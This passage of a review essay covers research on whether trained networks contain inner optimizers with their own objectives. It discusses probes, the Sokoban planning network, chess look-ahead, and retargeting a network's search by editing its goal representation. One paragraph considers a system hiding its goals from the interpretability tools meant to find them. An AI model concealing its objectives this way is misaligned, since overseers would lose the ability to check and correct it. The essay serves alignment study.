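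Colognese first described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information, then added a correction to the post after a commenter pointed out that the data processing inequality rules this out. The comparison between the three networks still holds, because they all receive the same images and differ only in how they process them. Training seems to have kept the cheese's position accessible where it was useful for choosing moves.

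Colognese then turned the result into a crude detector, which would treat the network as pursuing the gem and shut it down if the gem scored higher than the cheese. This requires a list of candidate targets in advance, and it cannot distinguish a network that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both must represent the cheese's location. It also fails on the corner-seeking network, because when he probed for the top-right corner, every network tracked it, including the untrained one. This is the most serious limit for certification, because the corner-seeker is the network whose behaviour departs from what its designers rewarded.

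The experiment barely tested the proposal's second property, use by action selection. Colognese had no method for locating action selection and assumed that it happens in the middle and later layers. He concedes that, even in principle, the two properties do not distinguish objectives from other things that action selection uses, such as information about the world. In his own results, the probes also found the mouse's position, which was as necessary for choosing a path as the cheese's but was not an objective.

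### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied similar questions in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. The model received a grid drawn in text, one token per square, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It reasoned in writing and then moved one step up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from empty rooms to dense mazes. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it did not have to explore or remember what it had seen.

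Arghal and colleagues gave the probes activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason, together with the coordinates of one square. The probes classified that square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open, or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map. A linear probe classified only about 39% of squares correctly, but a small two-layer network classified about 70% correctly. The two-layer probe identified the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, though it also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. The square rated most likely to be the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. The decoded maps showed walls less clearly.

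They do not compare these maps with probes on an untrained network. The raw grid would be an odd baseline, since its text states what every square is and a probe reading it could score 100%. The maps show that the model had gathered a blurred version of the grid into a few tokens that do not themselves depict it. The gap between the linear and two-layer probes leaves some doubt about how much of the map the probe computed itself.

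Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That seems plausible, although with only four possible moves, some of the agreement must be due to chance. At every grid size, the model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid than on the decoded map (97.3% against 90.1% on the smallest), so the maps probably leave out information the model uses.

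They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from the same few tokens. After the model had reasoned, the best decoder got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning. But for sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better on activations from before the reasoning. From those activations, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The map's overall accuracy also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, with clear losses for the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the choice of the next move.

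Guessing is a weak baseline for plans, however. An agent crossing an open room often moves in a straight line, so a decoder that read only the next direction and repeated it would do much better than guessing. Arghal and colleagues had the decoder predict all ten moves at once so that later predictions could not build on earlier ones, but it could still repeat one direction. To check whether the decoder was solving the maze itself, they tried larger decoders. A four-layer decoder did not consistently beat a two-layer one, but with 3,000 training runs, overfitting might have held it back.

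Low probe scores can also mislead, because the network may contain information that the probe fails to read. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives the token for its chosen action a probability close to 1, so the move is nearly settled, but the decoder still got it wrong a third of the time.

These probes do not explain why a useless key sometimes drew the agent off its route. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent collected it and reached the goal in every run, so it can use a key when it needs one. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and does not always suppress the association. Their probes had no category for keys, and adding one would probably not settle whether the agent has a weak goal of collecting them, because a key that merely distracts the model would also have to affect its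 activations.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information they decoded. They took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, and copied activations from the run on one grid into the run on the other, a technique called activation patching. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about the maps decoded at the end of the prompt. The researchers describe their results as largely correlational.

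### Decodable information and information in use

A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use, and it can fail to decode information that the network does use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks trained on sequences of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent one still open. Probes could decode that bracket, the depth of nesting and a measure of distance within the nested structure. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the network's access to the most recent open bracket ruined it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of mismatch in networks that count objects in images. Replacing activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count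 from them. In the final layer, probes on the parts of the image containing the objects decoded the count well, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer.

So a probe for a goal can find information that the network ignores and miss information that drives its choice. The probe's weights do not help much in identifying which information the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe on a language model into sparse autoencoder features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour.

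Stronger evidence comes from using the decoded information to change what a network does. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model programming tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens, whose combined output encodes the next step. When they fed that output into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was being performed, the answer matched the next step more than 90% of the time, several tokens before the model began to write it. Inserting the same output while the model was working on a program in another language made it carry out the same step, in different code, in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones, so these figures are somewhat high.

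The transplants show that the encoding can direct the model's actions, which a probe alone cannot show. But when Sen Sharma and colleagues cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model still did the next step about as well as before. Performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250 heads, so other heads carry the same information. The encoded steps come from the prompt, and they propose that the model keeps rereading them there as it writes. The experiment is evidence about how a model follows an instruction, but it does not test whether training has left an objective in the weights or whether the model searches by comparing options against that objective.

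## Finding a search mechanism: the Sokoban network and other cases

Finding out whether a network searches requires some idea of what search would look like inside it. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) starts from algorithms that nearly everyone accepts as search. A* looks for a short route by repeatedly extending the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance left. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations and spends more effort on those that score well. Both generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow the options. Evolution and gradient descent do something similar, but people disagree about whether they count as search.

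The main alternative to search is a large collection of heuristics. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gives the example of a network that has learned to recognize knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) and plays them because they tend to be good. Such a network could choose strong moves without representing future positions.

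Some computations fall between the two. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the non-profit FAR.AI, described one to Filan. His team trained a network on mazes and found that it blacked out every square with walls on three sides, then did the same with the new dead ends this created, until only the route to the goal remained. He thought this could be called planning, though it works only in mazes without loops. The network never compares one route with another, so it probably isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

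A real search could also be hard to recognise. A human chess player may ask which threats any good move has to answer before considering specific moves. NicholasKees and janus point out that an investigator who looked only for a list of candidate moves would miss this.

They also give a reason to expect less search in transformers, the design behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so training would have to produce a separate copy of the procedure for evaluating options at every layer that needs it. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can reuse one procedure. The most detailed claim to have found an inner optimizer is about a recurrent network.

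### The game, the network and its pauses

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets, one box at a time. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The reward is +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Solving a level in 30 steps without taking a box off a target therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

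Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019 and called it a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. It carries a hidden state from one move to the next. This state is a stack of grids called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The network has three layers of 32 channels and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no planning procedure. It has about 1.29 million weights.

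Guez and colleagues suspected that the network planned, partly because it solved more levels when it processed the opening position several times before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. Garriga-Alonso, a co-author, told Filan that this is a net figure, because with the extra steps the network also fails some levels that it solves without them. On the levels that it solved only with thinking steps, the network without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

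The network also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to take six thinking steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these versions stood still, and the total number of steps spent in cycles, including those spent standing still, stayed roughly constant. So most of the pacing seems to give the network more time to compute.

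Extra computation would also help a network that improved a single plan by rules of thumb, without comparing alternatives. The number of thinking steps a level needs does not correlate with the number of positions A* examines to solve it. This is evidence that the network does not closely copy A*, though it could still use another kind of search.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained their own DRC agent and fitted probes for box pushes and for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that used only the activations at one square did almost as well as probes that also used the neighbouring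 squares, so the network keeps each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

To test for influence, they built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent took the short route by default. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the right direction to the first square of the long one. When they made these edits in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The arrows decoded after an edit also showed the new route, which suggests that the agent had formed a different plan.

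The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples, in an analysis they describe as qualitative, where the decoded plan first takes an obvious but impossible route and then switches to a longer one. In other examples, the agent changes which box it will push to which target. The agent may have predicted that the first plan would fail, but a plan that stops growing at a wall could look the same.

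Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar conclusions about plans in 2024 but were more doubtful about search. Their probe could predict a box's moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and edits based on it changed the direction of a push. But they found no representation of how good each plan was and no sign that the network held several plans at once and chose between them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value.

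### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, an overlapping team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand and found that they could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. A high number in a "push right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box off that square to the right. The team sorted the channels into groups and tested several by editing them, measuring how often an edit made the agent take an alternative action they had chosen.

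| Group | Channels | What a high number marks | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave this square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave this square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Moves in two or more directions | not given |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's immediate next move | 98.9% |
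| Next action on every square | 4 | The same move, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not given |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify | not given |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. The earlier probes scored 82.5% for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement in comparable tests. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The score for agent movement is lower partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

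The network builds a plan with kernels, which are small patches of weights (3 by 3 squares in this case) that it applies at every position on the board. Each application can move information by one square. As a simplified example, suppose a row has five open squares, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a finished plan has high values on those four squares of a push-right channel.

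1. Kernels that read the board raise the value at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target.
2. Plan-extension kernels copy the values onwards. One copies the value at square 1 forwards to square 2, and another copies the value at square 4 backwards to square 3. The two ends have now met.
3. Signals from the box and the target stop the plan from running past them.

Other extension kernels turn corners, for example by passing activation from a "right" channel to a "down" channel. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so the plan tends to keep going straight until something blocks it.

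Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels spread these just as they spread positive ones, so a route that runs into a wall loses its activation from the wall back towards its start. In one 20 by 20 level, the route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. Negative values spread back along it, the alternative at the junction became active, and the new route connected with the one growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the original route instead extended through the wall towards the one growing from the box. When they repeated this on cases from 512 levels, the neighbouring square kept its activation in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9% for short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure partly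 to other uses of negative values in short-term channels.

A box may still have two equally good routes from the same square, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so whichever is slightly stronger suppresses the other within a few ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all selection. Removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. The long-term channels don't compete in this way, so the network can store a push for later at a square that another box has to cross first. Finally, the network copies the box's route into the agent-movement channels, and the next-action channels select the next move.

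To check that these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each chosen channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removes the memory of a plan but keeps whatever the network can compute immediately. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

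The account also predicts that the network will fail on long routes across large boards, because it trained only on small boards and the values fade as a route gets longer. It does fail on winding "zig-zag" levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, but multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. This seems to me the most convincing single test, because someone who misunderstood what those kernels do would have had little reason to try it.

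### Whether this is an inner optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this network settles whether agentic inner optimizers exist, and they have considerable evidence. They list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states an action leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a value that decides between plans. The path channels represent future positions of the boxes and the agent. The extension kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, and the negative values at walls mark impossible moves. Together these form part of a model of the game. The kernels' preference for straight lines guides exploration.

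The numbers in the path channels would be the fourth component. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, both spread along routes, and selection favours the higher value, so these values resemble an estimate of how good each push is. The training reward falls by 0.1 with every step, so a value that tracked it would be lower for a longer route, but these values do not fall with length. The network usually takes the shorter route because routes grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first.

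Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the hidden state by hand, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had built up higher activation, although the six extra pushes reduced its reward by 0.6. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. They conclude that the network values completing a valid plan soon, and that its preference for short plans is a by-product.

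The experiment shows how selection works, but it is weaker evidence that the network's objective differs from the reward. In ordinary play the network has to grow both routes from nothing, so the situation in the experiment would rarely arise. Breadth-first search also explores outwards one step at a time and returns the first route that arrives, so it finds shortest routes without storing their lengths. A preference can therefore result from the order of a computation without being stored as a number. The paper calls the departure from the reward benign.

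A more serious problem is that researchers have found no separately stored objective in the network. The entity channels record where the targets are, but this only describes the board. Plans lead boxes to targets because certain kernels raise path values next to the targets, and the same weights start the plan. In A*, one can identify the destination and the rule that compares routes, and change either one alone. In this network, the criterion for a good plan is spread over the kernels that start routes, extend them and settle conflicts. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. On a generous reading, the path values meet this requirement because they rank the options and selection depends on them. On a strict reading, they do not, because they are the running state of a procedure that happens to produce good plans.

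Selection is also local. Winner-takes-all compares directions at one square and never adds up the expected results of two whole plans. This may explain why the 2024 paper found no comparison of plans in the same kind of network that the 2025 paper calls an optimizer. The 2025 paper found a selection mechanism that the 2024 paper had missed, but it also accepted a looser form of evaluation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' slides for a 2026 conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the evaluation as "sort of a value function" and still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

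The interventions do little to identify the objective, because they change single moves and routes. None makes the network take boxes anywhere other than the targets, which would need an edit called retargeting. The best evidence of a lasting aim is probably the 2024 paper's remark that the network usually formed and followed a better plan once the researchers stopped pushing it towards a bad one. This fits an objective that survives interference, but a set of rules that always connects boxes to targets would recover in the same way.

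The agent sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first to save steps, and the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. The mechanism they describe connects individual boxes to targets, so it doesn't show whether the network pursues finishing the level, which earns a much larger reward. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. When two routes are equally strong, the weights favour "down" over "right", although the reward doesn't call for this. Garriga-Alonso told Filan that trained networks are probably not coherent agents with one aim, and may also contain mechanisms like "I just like going right". He thought this network might have some too, although training had selected it strongly for solving levels.

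Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all weights in four more networks trained from different random starts, although the selection pattern was clear in only most of them. In the main network, that pattern had formed after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a non-recurrent Sokoban network. Garriga-Alonso is an author of both lines of work, so they are not fully independent replications.

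### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network is small, and its grid of numbers matches the board, which makes a plan unusually easy to see. Jenner and colleagues studied a much larger network, with 109 million weights, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine runs a tree search that its programmers wrote. Jenner and colleagues removed this search and kept only the network that proposes moves, so any look-ahead they found would have to be inside the network. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

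They chose chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because they expected these to need more than simple heuristics. They then ran three tests. Moves by both players are counted, so the third move is the first player's second.

First, they patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Apart from the altered square and the square the first move lands on, the square that mattered most was usually the one where the third move would land. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged 0.55.

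Second, they found an attention head that copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single attention number in that head to zero lowered the log odds by over 1.5. The network computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position.

Third, a probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

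This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves. Jenner and colleagues say it doesn't establish search, because they looked at a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the network considers several sequences and processes information up to seven moves ahead, with large differences between positions. A certificate would still need the scores the network uses to compare those sequences.

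Look-ahead may work without determining which move the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move appeared in a middle layer and then disappeared, so the network played something else. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", almost half of which ended in checkmate, and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The tests still found look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

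Most forgotten solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers give more weight to concepts such as king safety. Steering against these preferences recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, the network's second output, trained to predict the result of the game, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

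So the network had computed a better option, could rate it as better, and still chose another. An investigator who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the choice to habits that make sense in most training positions and fail in rare tactical ones, though one could also read it as a sign of a second objective, playing safely. They also show that the training target would have favoured the correct move, so the network failed to do what training rewarded. Either way, a network can contain a search mechanism while other parts of it decide its final choice, so finding the mechanism is not enough to establish what the network pursues.

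### Optimization without agency, and planned rhymes

A quite different candidate is a transformer that learns from examples in its input without any change to its weights. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers carry out linear regression on such examples and are therefore inner optimizers of the regression error.

The idea is easiest to see with one number. Suppose the input contains pairs (*x*, *y*) and the network has to predict *y* for a new *x*. A gradient descent procedure would start with a slope of *w* = 0 and move it to reduce the squared error. With a step size of *η*, the first step gives

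*w* = *η* Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, so the prediction for a new *x* is *η* Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*).

An attention head can compute the same sum. It compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up what the earlier tokens carry, weighted by how well each one matches. If the match is *x*ᵢ*x* and the earlier token carries *y*ᵢ, the result is one step of gradient descent. This requires a simplified kind of attention without the usual normalisation. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), for which the right slope is 2, and a step size of 0.1, the first step gives *w* = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1 and predicts 3 for *x* = 3. A second step, which another layer could perform, uses the remaining errors of 1 and 2 to give *w* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 1.5. This predicts 4.5, closer to the right answer of 6.

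This meets part of the definition surprisingly well, since the computation moves towards settings that score better on a criterion. But it follows a slope rather than comparing options, and people disagree about whether gradient descent counts as search. The first step is also exactly a sum of earlier answers weighted by similarity, which could equally be called a heuristic. Taufeeque and colleagues object that solving a regression is not agentic behaviour. The two objectives also differ little here, because fitting the examples in the input is close to what training rewards. A network like this could therefore be an optimizer and pose little of the risk that drew Hubinger and colleagues to the subject.

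Language models show a more natural kind of planning when they write verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of that line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model therefore had more than one possible ending available and built its line towards one of them.

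This evidence covers generation and selection but leaves evaluation mostly open. The experiment does not show how the model compares "rabbit" with "habit", or whether a general procedure scores endings for sense and rhyme. One feature may have been more active because the words of the first line are more strongly associated with it. The aim of rhyming also comes from the task, so it is little evidence about any objective that training has left in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations rest on observed causal effects and hold only for the prompt under study, whereas their account of the Sokoban network comes from weights that apply to every board.

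## Changing what a network pursues by editing its goal representation

An edit that made the Sokoban network deliver boxes somewhere other than the targets would have been much better evidence of what the network pursues than the changed routes were. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed this kind of edit as a way to make AI systems safe. He called it "Just Retarget the Search" in his blog post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

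The proposal rests on two assumptions. One is that the system has an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to pursue, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility, which is roughly a readiness to accept correction. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because they are learning about the same world. The other assumption is that Hubinger and colleagues are right about inner optimizers, and that training produces a general-purpose search process which can work towards many different targets. Given both, Wentworth's recipe has three steps:

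1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the desired target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve that concept.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, since a person would set the objective directly, but choosing a good target would be as hard as before. Wentworth expects that investigators would have to compose the target out of the system's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and would have to repeat the edit during training while the search was still forming. He does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The pointer resolution problem*, a later post, adds that a system may well have a concept that is close to the one we care about but too fuzzy to aim a search at.

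A successful edit is useful for certification because of what it lets us infer about the network. Suppose a network guides a robot to room 12 from anywhere in a 50-room building. If it uses a separate rule for each room ("in room 3, turn left"), then sending the robot to room 30 means changing a large share of the rules. If one small edit sends the robot to room 30 from every starting point, the network cannot have stored its routes as responses tied to room 12. One part of the network must store the destination, and another part must work out the route to whatever destination is stored.

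That covers much, but not all, of what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. A thermostat is also easy to retarget, by turning the dial, but it doesn't compare options. Retargeting is stronger evidence of search when the new target is harder to reach by a simple rule such as "move towards it".

### The debate over whether there is a search to retarget

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the main objections in the comments on Wentworth's post. He thought the systems we care about would probably not contain a retargetable search, because the claim that they would is a specific one about how intelligence works and he found the arguments for it weak. He also argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics. A system that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it generates,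 and a new criterion for choosing among them would not necessarily help.

Wentworth replied that search need not mean trying everything, and mentioned A*, which always extends the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. Shah answered that this makes the problem worse, because anyone who retargets an A* search has to change both the target and the estimate. For example, a search might start at square 5 in a row numbered 0 to 10, with its estimate fixed by training as the distance to the old target, square 10. If someone changes the target to square 0 but leaves the estimate alone, the sum for square 6 is 1 + 4 = 5, and it is also 5 for squares 7 to 10. For square 4 it is 1 + 6 = 7. The search therefore examines all five squares on the wrong side first, and needs ten squares to reach its new target instead of five. A network with a fixed number of layers might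 run out of computation before it got there.

Wentworth answered that a general search can produce its own estimates by a method called relaxation. The search solves an easier version of the problem, for example a maze without walls, and uses the length of that solution as the estimate. In the maze, this gives the straight-line distance between any two points, so the estimate changes with the target. He expects trained systems to combine such methods with heuristics that depend on the environment but not on the goal.

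Shah then described two possible designs. In one, the whole system is a search for a single objective, and he saw no reason why training would not fill it with heuristics that suit only that objective. In the other, the system formulates one problem after another and passes each to a search subroutine. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. Such a search calls itself on smaller problems, and he would edit only the "outermost call", so that the system could still set its own subproblems while pursuing the chosen target. He thought people work like this, and gave the example of a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

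Shah accepted that a trained network could have this design, and that his point about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be tuned to what they were trained on, with search playing a minor part. He had not thought of the subroutine design as a mesa-optimizer, because he could not see what its mesa-objective would be. This matters a lot for certification, because if a search can take any problem, the objective lies in whatever chooses the problem, and an investigator who found only the search would not know what the system pursues.

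Another commenter pointed out that the chess engine Stockfish has a general search but gets its speed from specialised knowledge about winning, which would be nearly useless if someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. A reply accepted this but argued that such narrow systems do not pose the greatest risk. Stockfish is still clearly an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, so failure to retarget a network is weak evidence that it contains no inner optimizer, though success would be strong evidence that it does.

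A system might also hide its goals from the tools meant to locate them, and the edit would then change the wrong thing. Running the tools from the start of training might catch an objective before the system could hide it, though this would take a lot of resources. One commenter suggested using the tools to find out what a network is searching for and, if that is wrong, retraining the network instead of editing it.

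### Telling retargeting from steering

Changing a network's activations usually changes its behaviour, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show that an edit changed the network's goal. *ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robot control policies, replaced a policy's internal representation of the near future with one from a different target. The commands to the robot's joints changed by about 0.03 radians, a little under two degrees. The commanded movements favoured the other target by only about half a millimetre more than before, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.3 millimetres. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment could not establish that the edit had transferred the goal.

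Five conditions together would separate retargeting from this kind of effect.

1. There is one located edit. The investigator changes the same place for every new goal, and changes only what it contains. Otherwise the edit may carry instructions for reaching the goal.
2. The network reaches the new outcome from many starting points and by different routes.
3. The network stays competent. It should reach the new target about as reliably as it would if the investigator had changed the task itself.
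4. The edit works for goals the network never trained on. Without this, it might only be switching between habits that training had already formed.
5. Edits of equal size elsewhere in the network do not have the same effect.

Networks with an explicit goal input are a useful check because we know where the goal enters the network. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies that use a direction input to reach the goal, then altered that direction while keeping everything else the same. In a U-shaped maze, with 42 pairs of starts and goals and four initial headings, the policies reached the goal 45.8% of the time with the correct direction and 0.2% of the time with a reversed one. Success also fell substantially with a zero direction, a perpendicular direction, or the direction for another goal. When the task was to push a puck,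 reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often. These drops show that the policies depend on the direction. Showing retargeting would also require counting how often the robot reaches the other goal when given its direction.

Even a goal input that works may not refer to exactly what the investigator expects. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that heads for the nearest region that resembles the goal in its internal representation, even when a shorter path leads straight to the real goal. If an investigator wrote a new goal into that representation, the agent would pursue whatever is similar to that goal in the representation.

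### The maze network and its cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find and edit a goal inside a trained network. The network has 3.5 million weights, takes a picture of a maze as input and moves a mouse, which always starts at the bottom left. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes moves the mouse to the cheese and sometimes towards that corner.

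About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose high values followed it. They then tested whether these channels influence the mouse only by recording where the cheese is. If so, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. They tried this in 200 mazes at the "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the activations came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry other information that affects the mouse's moves.

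Mini and colleagues ran a control with eleven other channels chosen at random. They measured the average change in move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was in a random place. For the random channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%, so the location of the cheese made almost no difference. The numbers are small partly because averaging over every square hides large changes at a few important ones, but Mini and colleagues admit that the effect is weaker than they would expect if the cheese channels only tracked cheese.

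They then edited the channels by hand. Setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure how far they could redirect it, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes, targeted each open square in turn, and computed

*P* = (*π*(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × *π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *π*(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁))^(1/*t*),

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the edited network makes the right move at square *s*, and the product covers the *t* steps of the direct path from the start to the target. *P* is thus a typical probability of taking each correct step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. A mouse that took every correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a single wrong move only about 2.6% of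 the time, although it could still arrive after correcting its mistakes.

The edits steered the mouse best along the path to the top-right corner, where the mouse tends to go without them, and less well farther from that path. They still raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance. Moving the real cheese to a square worked better than any of the edits, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find.

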